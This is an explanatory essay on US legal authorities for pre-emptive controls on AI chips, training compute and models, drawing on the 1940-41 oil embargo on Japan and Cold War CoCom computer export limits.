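# Legal basis and timing for pre-emptive controls on AI training compute and exports

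## Compute, chips, models and the laws of peace, emergency and war

Since 2022 the United States and some of its allies have restricted trade in the hardware behind artificial intelligence (AI), and more recently in AI models, to prevent harm they expect but have not yet suffered. Such restrictions are pre-emptive controls. Most examples are American, because American companies design most of the chips and run most of the leading laboratories.

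The United States government has strong legal authority to restrict exports of a technology before it has done harm, but much weaker authority to restrict the technology within the country. Congress has given the executive branch permanent power to license exports based on how another country might use them, without any war, emergency or incident. No comparable federal statute covers a company that trains a model in Texas for American customers, so a President who wanted to stop that company would have to rely on a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

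### What a government can control

Training an AI model means running a very large calculation, often for months, on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. The calculation adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a question. Anyone who has the finished weights and enough chips can run the model.

A government can step in at three points. It can license the sale or export of chips. It can control training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) by requiring developers or cloud companies to report large training runs or get permission for them. Or it can restrict who receives or uses the finished model. Controls on the model are closest to the harm but the hardest to enforce, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, and nobody can recall a file from the internet. American law also has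 a gap here, because export rules generally do not cover software that its maker has published without restrictions, as the Institute for Law & AI notes in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. That exclusion would seem to cover models with openly released weights.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the practical point of control. Large-scale training takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can keep them from a buyer, which is far harder with data or algorithms. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed. A few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so a rule imposed on those firms constrains nearly everyone.

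The same paper lists weaknesses of compute controls. Better algorithms and chips lower the compute that a given capability requires, so a fixed threshold misses more models with that capability each year. Some narrow models, such as those for military use, could be dangerous with little compute. Controls also give buyers a reason to smuggle and rival countries a reason to build their own supply chains. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend that governments leave small-scale computing alone, periodically review the list of controlled technology, and use compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance.

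### FLOP and TPP

Training compute is the amount of work done in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second (Massey, 2025, *AI Foundation Models and National Security*), which measures a processor's speed.

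Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a developer gets 40 percent of that speed in practice, training one model with 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 98 days on 30,000 chips. A run like this is hard to hide because a cluster of that size draws tens of megawatts and starts with a very large order to a single supplier.

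For exports, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the export rules, needs a measure that applies to one chip in a box. It uses total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations, hence the 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers. The H100, in the version for large clusters, manages about 494.7 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers:

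2 × 494.7 × 16 ≈ 15,800

With 8-bit numbers, the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its score is the same. The formula includes bit length so that a manufacturer cannot change a chip's score merely by quoting its speed in a shorter format. If formats give different scores, the highest counts. The rules disregard the doubled speeds that Nvidia also advertises, which assume that the chip can skip zeros in the data.

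An exporter can work out a chip's total processing performance (TPP) from its data sheet before shipping it. Working out a model's training compute requires information from the developer or the data centre operator, so a rule about training runs needs a reporting duty.

### Before or after the event, licence or ban

Governments also restrict technology in response to events. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies cut off chip sales within days to weaken an army that was already fighting. Restrictions imposed in advance are harder to justify because they rest on a forecast. If the harm never occurs, critics can say it was never going to, and the government will struggle to prove them wrong. The two kinds of restriction overlap, since an embargo imposed after one invasion may also aim to prevent another.

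A control's severity also depends on whether it bans a sale outright or requires a licence, which makes the sale illegal unless an official approves it. The effect of a licence requirement depends on how officials treat applications. With a presumption of approval, it mostly gives officials information about who is buying. With a presumption of denial, it is close to a ban, but officials can relax it for a single customer without changing the rule. Most American controls on AI chips are licence requirements.

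### Four kinds of American authority

The President can use peacetime export law, emergency law, industrial mobilisation law and, in a declared war, the law on trading with the enemy. The table shows the main differences between them.

| | Export licensing: Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) | Declared emergency: International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) | Industrial mobilisation: Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) | War: Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 (TWEA) |
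|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce, on the President's behalf, in consultation with State, Defense and Energy | President | President, who delegates much of the power to agencies | President, once the country is at war |
| Finding needed | No emergency; the control must serve purposes listed in the statute | An "unusual and extraordinary" threat, at least in substantial part from abroad, and a declared emergency | Need for national defence; for priority orders, also scarcity | A state of war |
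| Domestic activity | Only at the edges, mainly releases of technology to foreign persons | Only where a foreign country or national has an interest in the property | Yes | Banking and currency, and property with a foreign interest |
| Duration | Permanent | One year, renewable without limit | Until a sunset date, now December 11, 2026 | The length of the war |
| What a court can review | Constitutional claims and clear excess of authority; the usual review statute does not apply | Whether the action fits the statute; rarely whether the emergency is real | Whether the order fits the statute; little case law on restrictive uses | Claims by non-enemies for the return of seized property; otherwise strong deference |

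**Export licensing.** ECRA is the main statute. Its statement of policy, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, allows controls on items that "would make a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of US national security. It also allows controls to preserve American military superiority. The wording is about the future throughout, so a well-grounded forecast is enough to justify them. Officials are to use controls "only to the extent necessary" and only after full consideration of the effect on the economy. The policy also includes a warning that controls by one country alone tend to work less well on goods that buyers can easily get elsewhere.

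However, a company that thinks BIS has ignored those conditions has little recourse. The U.S. Code's section on ECRA procedure exempts the act from the ordinary statutory rules on public comment and judicial review. The main check on a badly reasoned control is therefore political, and the same section requires the President to notify one committee in each chamber before amending the export regulations.

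The U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Commerce broad powers to attach conditions to licences, suspend or revoke them, and detain or seize goods that are about to leave the country illegally. The Secretary can also notify an individual company that it now needs a licence, using an "is-informed letter", as BIS has done more than once with AI companies. These powers are narrower inside the United States, where they apply mainly through the "deemed export" rule, under which showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as exporting it. That could matter a good deal to a laboratory with many foreign researchers. Congress has also let the government license what Americans do, as well as what they ship, but only for a short list of activities, such as work on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and work for foreign military, security or intelligence services.

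**Declared emergency.** Under IEEPA the President can block or prohibit almost any transaction in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, but must first declare a national emergency over a specific threat. A new threat needs a new declaration. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for the President to Impose Tariffs* (2025), no agency has to investigate or make findings of fact beforehand. An emergency ends on its anniversary unless the President gives notice that it will continue, and the President can renew it this way indefinitely. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the President can veto the resolution, so in practice Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

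Judges seldom question the emergency declaration itself, but they do review whether the statute permits the action taken. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The Court also read the statute as including the power to prevent or prohibit exports, so the ruling leaves the use of IEEPA to restrict chip sales largely intact.

**Industrial mobilisation.** The DPA is the only one of the four written mainly for domestic companies. Title I lets the President require firms to prioritise government contracts, and to allocate materials and facilities. Title III provides subsidies and loans. Title VII includes a power to collect information from industry. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) that, to use Title I, the President must judge the step "necessary or appropriate to promote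 the national defense". He or she must also find that the material is scarce and critical, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Title I does not currently require a declared emergency. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026 would limit priority orders to declared emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

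In theory, a President could use Title I to slow AI down by allocating scarce chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, or by ordering the other companies to do different work first. The Institute for Law & AI describes both possibilities and calls them unprecedentedly aggressive. When the institute wrote its survey, no administration had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used priority orders to increase production of masks and ventilators, and Title I is an awkward tool for reducing production.

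The DPA also has to be renewed repeatedly, and it sometimes lapses. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950 and lists lapses from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. Most of the Act was then due to expire on September 30, 2026. The stopgap text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved that date to December 11. It became law in early September, as GovCon Wire reported in *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

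**War.** In a declared war, the President can use TWEA to freeze foreign property or to "vest" it, which means taking ownership of it for the United States. A person who is not an enemy can sue to get property back. TWEA would not cover an American laboratory with no foreign interest in it. Congress filled such gaps with new statutes in the Second World War, and it would probably do so again. The more immediate limit is that these powers depend on a declared war, and Congress has not declared one since 1942.

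Under international law, a country at war may also stop neutral merchant ships at sea and capture contraband, meaning goods bound for the enemy that are useful in the fighting. A prize court then rules on the capture. Advanced chips would probably count as contraband. In peacetime, the United States has no general right to stop a foreign ship on the high seas just for carrying Nvidia processors, so it must work through exporters and friendly governments.

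### Why Congress split the emergency law from the war law

Until 1977, section 5(b) of TWEA covered both war and emergency. The House Committee on International Relations' *Trading With the Enemy Act* (1977) traces how that happened. Congress passed the Act in 1917 to regulate dealings with the enemy, and exempted transactions wholly within the United States. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt used it to close the banks, although the country was at peace. Congress approved this after the fact, extended section 5(b) to any national emergency a President declared, and removed the exemption for domestic transactions. The bill became law eight hours after its introduction, before anyone had printed it.

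Presidents then found more uses for section 5(b). Roosevelt froze foreign assets before the United States entered the Second World War, and in August 1941 had the Federal Reserve control consumer credit, on the theory that a shop selling durable goods on credit was a kind of bank. In 1968 President Lyndon Johnson restricted American investment abroad under the emergency Harry Truman had declared over Korea in 1950. Truman's emergency was still in force in 1977, and embargoes on Cuba, North Korea, Vietnam and Cambodia depended on it. Presidents also used section 5(b) to keep the export regulations in force several times when the export control statute lapsed.

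The committee concluded that section 5(b) had become "essentially an unlimited grant of authority". It was most troubled that an old declaration could support new measures unrelated to the original crisis. The U.S. Congress, in *Public Law 95-223* (1977), therefore confined section 5(b) to wartime and created IEEPA for situations short of war. The new law tied each use of power to a named foreign threat and required reports to Congress every six months. It left out the powers to take ownership of foreign property and to regulate purely domestic transactions. In 2001, Congress restored a limited power to confiscate foreign property when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked.

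The reform only partly worked. Existing embargoes could continue under TWEA if the President renewed them each year, and the Cuba embargo still does. Emergencies under IEEPA have often lasted for decades. Export controls depended on IEEPA from 2001 until 2018 because the older export statute had lapsed. Congress replaced that statute with ECRA in 2018, and export controls no longer require an emergency.

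### When the President acts without a statute

The leading case on presidential power without clear statutory backing is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three because neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution gave him that power. Later courts have relied mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential actions by their relation to Congress. The President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress has decided. Truman's seizure fell into the last category because Congress had considered letting Presidents seize plants in labour disputes in 1947 and had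 declined.

A chip control under ECRA clearly falls in Jackson's strongest category. An order to halt a domestic training run without statutory authority would fall in the uncertain category at best, and its legal position would be weaker if Congress had recently debated such a power and refused it. The President also could not take over the data centre under the DPA, because Congress let the Act's original power to requisition property expire in 1953. Other statutes still allow narrower seizures, chiefly of plants that refuse defence orders when war is under way or imminent.

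## The American embargo on Japan, 1940 to 1941

In 1938 the United States asked its companies not to sell aircraft to Japan, and in 1941, while still at peace, it cut off almost all of Japan's oil. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor about four months after the oil stopped, and people who argue that an embargo can provoke a war usually cite this case. The embargo was only partly pre-emptive, because Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. But by 1941 much of the worry in Washington was about an attack on South-East Asia that had not yet happened.

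### From a request to a licence

The first step toward the embargo had no legal force. In June 1938 Secretary of State Cordell Hull condemned the bombing of Chinese civilians, and on July 1 Joseph Green, chief of the State Department's Office of Arms and Munitions Control, wrote to 148 people and companies in the aircraft trade. Green said the department would still issue export licences for countries that bombed civilians, but "with great regret". This "moral embargo" worked, and the State Department's wartime history, *Relations With Japan 1938-1940*, records that aircraft exports to Japan stopped. In December 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt's *Statement Discouraging the Sale of Airplanes to Belligerents Who Bomb Civilians* extended the request to materials for building aircraft. Later that month the department added plans, plants and technical information for making high-grade aviation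 fuel. Two American oil companies then cancelled contracts with Japan, according to Jaeik Ahn's *From a Japanese Asset Freeze to a De Facto Japanese Embargo* (2024).

Before imposing a compulsory embargo, the United States had to end its 1911 commercial treaty with Japan. Japan complained that even the moral embargo breached the treaty, and the State Department answered by pointing to its earlier statements on the bombing of civilians. A compulsory embargo would have been harder to defend, because the treaty's most-favoured-nation clause barred the United States from treating trade with Japan worse than trade with other countries. Washington gave the required six months' notice in July 1939, and the treaty ended in January 1940. Making an embargo lawful had therefore taken half a year and given Japan warning that one might come.

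On July 2, 1940, shortly after the fall of France, a new defence act, usually called the Export Control Act, became law. Section 6 let the President prohibit or curtail exports of munitions, machinery and materials when "necessary in the interest of national defense". Roosevelt (1940) quoted the section in full in *Proclamation No. 2413*. The section did not require a war, a declared emergency or a finding about the buyer's conduct, but it was due to expire in June 1942 unless Congress renewed it. The official reason for the controls, which was partly true, was to keep scarce materials at home for rearmament. This reason also let the government stop sales to Japan without naming Japan.

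Roosevelt used the act the same day to require licences for 26 basic materials, from aluminium to wool, as well as various chemicals, aircraft parts and machine tools. Oil and scrap metal were not on the list. Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau wanted to stop all oil shipments to Japan, but Sumner Welles, then acting Secretary of State, objected that this could push Japan into war with Britain. The compromise was a second proclamation on July 26, *Administration of Section 6 of the Act*, which required licences for petroleum products, a fuel additive called tetraethyl lead, and iron and steel scrap. The regulations covered aviation fuel only at 87 octane or above. Ahn reports that, according to the historian Jonathan Utley, this threshold protected supplies of the 100-octane fuel that American forces used, while leaving Japan free to buy fuel up to 86 octane.

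In September 1940, as Japanese troops moved into northern Indochina and Japan allied itself with Germany and Italy, the United States announced that it would stop scrap exports to all destinations except Britain and the Western Hemisphere. The ban took effect on October 16. Japan's ambassador said that his government might consider it an "unfriendly act". By the time of *Executive Order 8640* in January 1941, Roosevelt had issued seven control proclamations, and the United States no longer exported copper, lead, zinc, machine tools or most iron and steel to Japan, though it still exported ordinary petrol and crude oil.

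### How the fuel control leaked

Charles Yost, a State Department licensing official, described the results of the octane limit in an April 1941 memorandum, *The Export of Petroleum Products to Japan*. Since July 1940 the department had licensed about 9.2 million barrels of gasoline for Japan, more than twice what Japan normally imported in a year from all sources before the war. Most of it could be used in aircraft as it was or after very simple processing. Many applicants stated openly that the Japanese army or navy would use it for flying. The department had also licensed about 22 million barrels of crude oil, and Japan was concentrating on the grades that yielded the most aviation fuel. Yost noted that the public believed Japan could not get such fuel.

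Yost wanted to lower the octane limit, put all petroleum products under licence and cap sales at pre-war quantities. Even he allowed for delay in his timetable, partly so that Japan could first renew an oil contract in the Dutch East Indies.

A gradual control gives the target warning and time to stockpile, and a narrow technical limit lets it buy something nearly as good. Ahn reports that after the United States gave notice that it would end the treaty, Japanese officials set up special import schemes that had brought in an extra 1.37 million kilolitres of oil (about 8.6 million barrels) by February 1941. The gradual steps also gave time to the United States, which was short of ships, aircraft and trained men in 1940. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on which country used it better, and Japan was using it to stockpile oil through the spring of 1941.

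### A stock that runs down

Japan produced very little oil. The historian Edward Miller, whose figures Ahn cites, put Japan's total oil demand in 1938 at 7.31 million kilolitres, of which 15 percent came from Japan, its colonies and the puppet state of Manchukuo in north-east China. About three quarters came from the United States. The Japanese historian Satoshi Iwama gives lower totals but a similar American share, 71 percent of imports.

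In the spring of 1941 the US Navy's intelligence office and the Export Control Administration each studied what would happen if America and its allies cut off Japan's oil. They concluded that Japan had stored enough for about two years of war and could get more only by seizing the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. They also thought a ban on aviation fuel alone would be pointless because Japan's refineries could make their own from crude, so an embargo would have to be total to hurt Japan.

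Simple arithmetic shows why a total embargo sets a deadline. EBSCO, in a reference article on the embargo, gives Japan's supply as three years in peacetime or a year and a half at war, which means that war would double the rate of use. If Japan waited *w* years before fighting, it would have fuel for this many years of war:

(3 − *w*) / 2

If Japan fought at once, it would have enough fuel for 18 months of war. After a year's wait it would have enough for 12 months, and after two years only six. Each month of negotiation therefore used up about two weeks of wartime fuel. If Japanese planners expected to need a year to capture foreign oil wells, repair them and ship the oil home, they would have had to attack by about August 1942, a year after the cut-off, or accept that they could not fight at all. On these figures, Japan still had about 16 months of wartime fuel when it attacked in December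 1941.

The real deadline was less exact, because Japan could ration fuel and outsiders did not know how much it had stored. A July 1941 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, put the reserve at 15 million barrels and imports at 40 million barrels a year, so the reserve could replace imports for only four and a half months. But every estimate implied that Japan would be weaker in 1942 than in 1941. American rearmament would also weaken Japan's relative position, which gave Japanese leaders who thought war likely a further reason to start it early.

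### The freeze of July 1941

In early July 1941 Washington learned that Japan had decided to occupy southern Indochina, from which it could threaten the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. On July 26 Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. *Executive Order 8832* did this in a few lines by adding Japan and China to a freezing order of April 1940. The Chinese government had asked for China to be included.

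The legal authority was section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act, which since 1933 had also covered declared emergencies in peacetime. In his *Statement on the Executive Order on Freezing Japanese and Chinese Assets*, Roosevelt relied on the "unlimited" emergency he had declared that May, so he did not need another declaration for Japan. The freezing programme had also moved beyond its original purpose, which was to keep the property of Norway, Denmark and other invaded countries out of German hands. Congress endorsed the programme by joint resolution in 1940, and by June 1941 it covered Germany and Italy too, as the State Department's list of *Measures for the maintenance of neutrality of the United States* shows.

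A freeze on bank accounts worked as a trade control because Japan paid for its purchases in dollars. A Japanese oil buyer now needed an export licence for the oil and a second licence, from the Treasury, to release the money. The freeze also affected goods that never entered the United States, because Japan settled much of its trade with Latin America through American bank accounts. In an August 7 memorandum, the Treasury Department (1941) noted that it was holding a group of licence applications for such payments without acting on them.

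Roosevelt did not order a complete oil embargo. At a cabinet meeting on July 18 he opposed one, because he thought Japan would respond by attacking the Dutch East Indies, spreading the war across the Pacific. On July 24, according to the diary of Interior Secretary Harold Ickes, he said he wanted a rope around Japan's neck, ready to tighten, but did not want to strangle it yet. Notes by the Treasury's Daniel Bell record that the President refused to exempt oil from the freeze. Officials could vary the policy from day to day without a new order.

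Welles then sent Roosevelt a written plan, filed as *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt*, to let Japan buy lower-grade petroleum products up to the amounts it had normally bought in 1935 and 1936. Roosevelt approved it. On August 1 the government revoked oil licences for most of the world, including Japan, so that officials could issue new ones within those limits. The Nelson Evening Mail (1941), a New Zealand newspaper, headlined its report *NO OIL FOR JAPAN*, although the report explained that sales of some products could continue at pre-war levels.

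### From a quota to an embargo

Applications to release Japanese money went to a three-man committee from the State, Treasury and Justice departments, led by Assistant Secretary of State Dean Acheson. On July 29 Acheson told the committee that Welles thought it best to take no action on them for the time being. A State Department economist proposed a two-week halt, followed by limited trade in which Japan would sell silk and buy oil. The halt took effect, but the limited trade that was supposed to follow never began.

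Meanwhile, export licensing was still operating as if there were a quota. Under its August 7 procedure, the Treasury refused oil payments unless the buyer had an export licence, which implied that a buyer with one might be able to pay. A note to *The Acting Secretary of State to Collectors of Customs* (1941) records that by August 11 the State Department had licensed some oil for Japan and told customs in Los Angeles to let it leave once the Treasury agreed. But on August 16 Acheson reported to Welles that Japan had export licences for $180,000 of the $2.1 million of oil it had applied for, and that the committee was blocking payment even for that.

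Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt wanted the embargo. Ahn summarises two versions of the older view that he did not. Irvine Anderson blamed bureaucratic confusion, while Utley blamed Acheson for imposing an embargo the President had not chosen. Ahn disagrees with both, pointing out that the cabinet had deliberately left day-to-day decisions to the committee and that Welles told Roosevelt the committee was holding applications. On August 28, when Japan's ambassador complained that no oil was coming, Roosevelt answered that Japan could buy its quota, but did nothing to make that possible. Timothy Lehmann (2009) goes further and describes the embargo as the deliberate product of a strategy dating back to the years after the First World War.

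Ahn argues persuasively that Acheson had authority to delay and that Roosevelt knew enough to intervene. The evidence that Roosevelt actively wanted a total embargo is weaker, because it consists largely of his silence. The written policy he approved set a quota, and the committee was stricter than that policy.

In any licensing system, officials can turn a limit into a ban by not answering applications. Because they don't have to issue an order, Congress has nothing to debate and the target has nothing to negotiate over. To restore the original policy, a senior official must notice and overrule them, which becomes harder over time because resuming sales looks like a concession. Japan could judge American policy only by whether the tankers sailed, and the difference between a quota and a ban mattered greatly to it.

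The embargo also depended on other oil producers. Hansard (1941) records a British minister telling the House of Commons on July 31 that the government now controlled all financial dealings between Britain and Japan and would keep in close touch with Washington. The Dutch colonial authorities stopped their oil too, but wanted to discuss the political consequences first, since Japan was likely to attack them. The State Department did not formally tell both allies that the freeze had stopped American oil, or ask them to keep to the same policy, until September 26 and 27.

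### Deterrence, delay or provocation

American officials had understood that an oil embargo might provoke Japan to attack. In September 1940 Ambassador Joseph Grew warned from Tokyo that Japan's army or navy would probably respond to one with a sudden strike, perhaps without the Japanese government's knowledge. *Relations With Japan 1938-1940* attributes similar fears to the heads of the American army and navy. The State Department published that account during the war, when it had good reason to want to appear far-sighted, but Roosevelt's remarks in cabinet in July 1941 are consistent with it.

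There is little evidence that the partial controls deterred Japan. It moved into northern Indochina two months after the aviation fuel limit and into southern Indochina nine months after the scrap ban. Roosevelt had hoped that continued oil sales would keep Japan from attacking the Dutch East Indies, and Japan did not attack them while it could still buy American oil, though it may have had other reasons to wait.

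Some historians think the controls came too late. Herbert Feis, an economist who had worked in the State Department, called his chapter on 1937 "The Last, Lost Good Chance" in *The Road to Pearl Harbor* (1950). Japan had no German alliance and no foothold in Indochina that year. But an embargo then would have required Congress and the public to accept a risk of war that very few Americans wanted, and the 1911 treaty was still in force.

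Miller (2023), in *Bankrupting the Enemy* (first published in 2007), puts more weight on the final step, the freeze, and argues that the United States forced Japan into international bankruptcy to deter it. In his account, the freeze mattered more than any list of banned goods because Japan could not spend its dollars on anything. Scott Sagan, in a 1988 article on the origins of the war, rejects the idea that Japan's leaders were simply irrational and describes their long debate between two courses they disliked. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) starts much earlier, with army officers who concluded after the First World War that Japan had to be self-sufficient. An embargo confirmed the fears of people who already worried about depending on foreign suppliers.

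Most plausibly, the embargo largely determined when the war came, and Japan's aims were the deeper cause. Hull had concluded by August 2 that only force would stop Japan, and Ahn argues that the two governments' plans for East Asia were incompatible. The embargo might still have worked as a bargaining tool. On August 8 Japan proposed a meeting between Roosevelt and Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe, which suggests that the pressure was having some effect. The next day Welles told a senior British diplomat that Washington should use talks to postpone a fight, without relaxing its economic measures at all. Postponement suited the United States, but Japan used up more of its fuel each month. Japan therefore faced a deadline, with no realistic way to get the oil back short of abandoning its policy.

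### Why chips are not oil

Some writers apply the case to China today. *Unconscious Provocations*, a paper on American policy before 1941, contends that the United States and China are repeating some of the mistakes that led to the Pacific War. The comparison with AI chips is weaker than it looks because chips, unlike oil, are not used up. A country that loses access to new chips can run its existing ones for years. It falls behind its rivals, which may greatly alarm its leaders, but its forces do not come to a halt on a predictable date. The chip controls are also a partial embargo, while the freeze of 1941 stopped nearly all trade between the United States and Japan.

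Conquest is also a less promising remedy for a shortage of chips than for a shortage of oil. Japan could hope to capture oil wells and pump them, but an army that captured a chip factory would still need foreign machines, spare parts, chemicals and engineers to run it. A country short of chips has more to gain from smuggling, stockpiling before a control takes effect and building its own industry. Japan could not produce its own oil in the same way because it did not have the oil in the ground.

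The comparison is stronger for how officials ran the controls. Limits on octane and on chip performance both give buyers a reason to order products just below the threshold.

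## Cold War technology controls and the computers they covered

The United States continued to require export licences after the Second World War. The 1940 statute that Roosevelt had used against Japan was temporary, but Congress extended it several times, at first mainly because food, chemicals and raw materials were scarce. By late 1948 officials were requiring licences for exports to the Soviet bloc, and the Export Control Act of 1949 gave them a peacetime statute for doing so. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991) reports that Congress still regarded the controls as temporary. Congress then renewed the act seven times before replacing it in 1969 with a law that gave more weight to trade.

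The 1949 act listed three purposes: relieving shortages, supporting foreign policy and protecting national security. It did not specify which security threats Congress had in mind. Officials had wide discretion over what to control, and their rules were largely exempt from public comment and judicial review. ECRA retains both the discretion and the exemptions.

The controls were pre-emptive because they were meant to prepare for a war that had not begun. In 1952 NATO decided to rely on better weapons, since it could not match the number of Soviet troops. Wallerstein and Snyder argue that this decision committed the alliance to withholding technology for as long as its defence depended on a technical lead. The technology embargo was partial and meant only to keep the Soviet Union behind, so it could continue indefinitely, whereas the oil embargo on Japan would have forced a crisis within about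 two years.

### How CoCom worked

American controls would have achieved little if Western Europe had sold the same goods. In January 1950 the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris with seven members, and by 1953 it had fifteen, including West Germany and Japan. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, described CoCom in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) as an informal body with no treaty and probably no written agreement. CoCom's decisions had legal effect only when members put them into national law.

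CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. The industrial list caused most of the arguments because it covered civilian products with military uses, such as jet engines and computers. Some items on it were embargoed, others were limited in quantity, and the rest were only monitored after sale. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958.

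A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to seek a one-time exception, but any other member could block it because all CoCom decisions had to be unanimous. In 1977 members considered 1,087 requests and rejected only 31. The United States had objected to 30 of those. It also made the most requests, largely because its companies led the world in computers. CoCom's procedures called for an answer within 18 days, but reviews in Washington often took much longer. Some allies suspected that the Americans were delaying European sales to help their own companies.

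At first the United States had a good deal of leverage over its allies. In the Battle Act of 1951, it threatened to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe, but by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

The United States never cut off any country's aid under the act. This does not prove that the allies complied, because the President could waive the penalty when cutting aid would harm American security, and an approved CoCom exception gave him grounds for a waiver. Once the aid dwindled, CoCom survived mainly because its members found it useful. The Office of Technology Assessment noted, for example, that the list gave Japan a convenient reason to refuse Chinese or Soviet requests for sensitive goods.

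Members were much less willing to accept controls that the United States imposed alone. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration restricted exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union and applied the rule to foreign companies that used American parts. In response, Britain and France legally barred companies on their territory from complying. According to Wallerstein and Snyder, the dispute made allies suspicious of American motives in CoCom for years.

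### Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom had no power to enforce its controls, so it depended on each country's licensing officials to catch forbidden sales. The best-known failure involved Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by Toshiba, and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (King's College London, 2014) reports that Toshiba Machine supplied a Soviet trading organisation linked to the KGB with four nine-axis milling machines for $17.4 million, and later with four five-axis machines for $10.7 million. Kongsberg supplied the computer controllers. The nine-axis machines could shape ship propellers 30 feet across.

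CoCom banned sales of milling machines with more than two axes to the Soviet bloc. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was selling a simpler model for civilian use, and Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its controllers were for less capable machines. Both governments approved the exports. By one account, an employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal exposed the scheme by reporting it to CoCom.

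The sale clearly broke the rules, but its military effect remains uncertain. American officials said the machines let the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers, which would make its submarines harder to find. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to be much use. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that American authorities had contradicted one another on whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale. Toshiba claimed the Soviet Union already had similar French equipment.

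The criminal penalties were light. The three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had expired, so a Tokyo court could convict Toshiba Machine only for the parts and software it had sent afterwards. The court fined the company about $15,700 and gave two executives suspended sentences. Japan's trade ministry did more damage by barring the company from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of over $100 million. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. Japan also raised the maximum prison term for such offences to five years and doubled its number of export investigators.

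The Senate passed a ban on most imports from the whole Toshiba group, and the Reagan administration threatened to veto it (Los Angeles Times, 1988). The trade act that became law in August 1988 included sanctions and provided for penalties on future violators whose sales seriously harmed the strategic balance. Only months before the affair, a move to loosen American controls had been gaining support, but the affair stopped it.

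### A computer limit that kept rising

Computers were particularly hard to control because they improved so quickly. CoCom first limited them by "processing data rate", in megabits per second. In 1984 it raised the limit for the Soviet bloc by half, to 48, according to a news report from the time, *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*. Tech Monitor later reported a rise to 78. In May 1990 the White House proposed raising the limit to 275, which would have freed most ordinary personal computers from the controls. Marlin Fitzwater, the President's press secretary, described the aim as "higher fences around fewer goods" in a statement on the changes (1990).

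The United States then adopted a different unit, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like TPP today, MTOPS accounted for the length of the numbers as well as the speed of the calculation. In *Computers*, a February 1994 rule, the Bureau of Export Administration (1994), as BIS was then called, raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. It did not invite public comment first, reasoning that the rule concerned military or foreign affairs.

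From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in the group that included China, Russia and India. It draws on *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

| Date of change | Computers above this level needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
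| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The dates from 1999 onward are those of the President's announcements. The limit rose about 27-fold in six years, doubling roughly every 15 months on average. Military buyers had a lower limit until August 2000.

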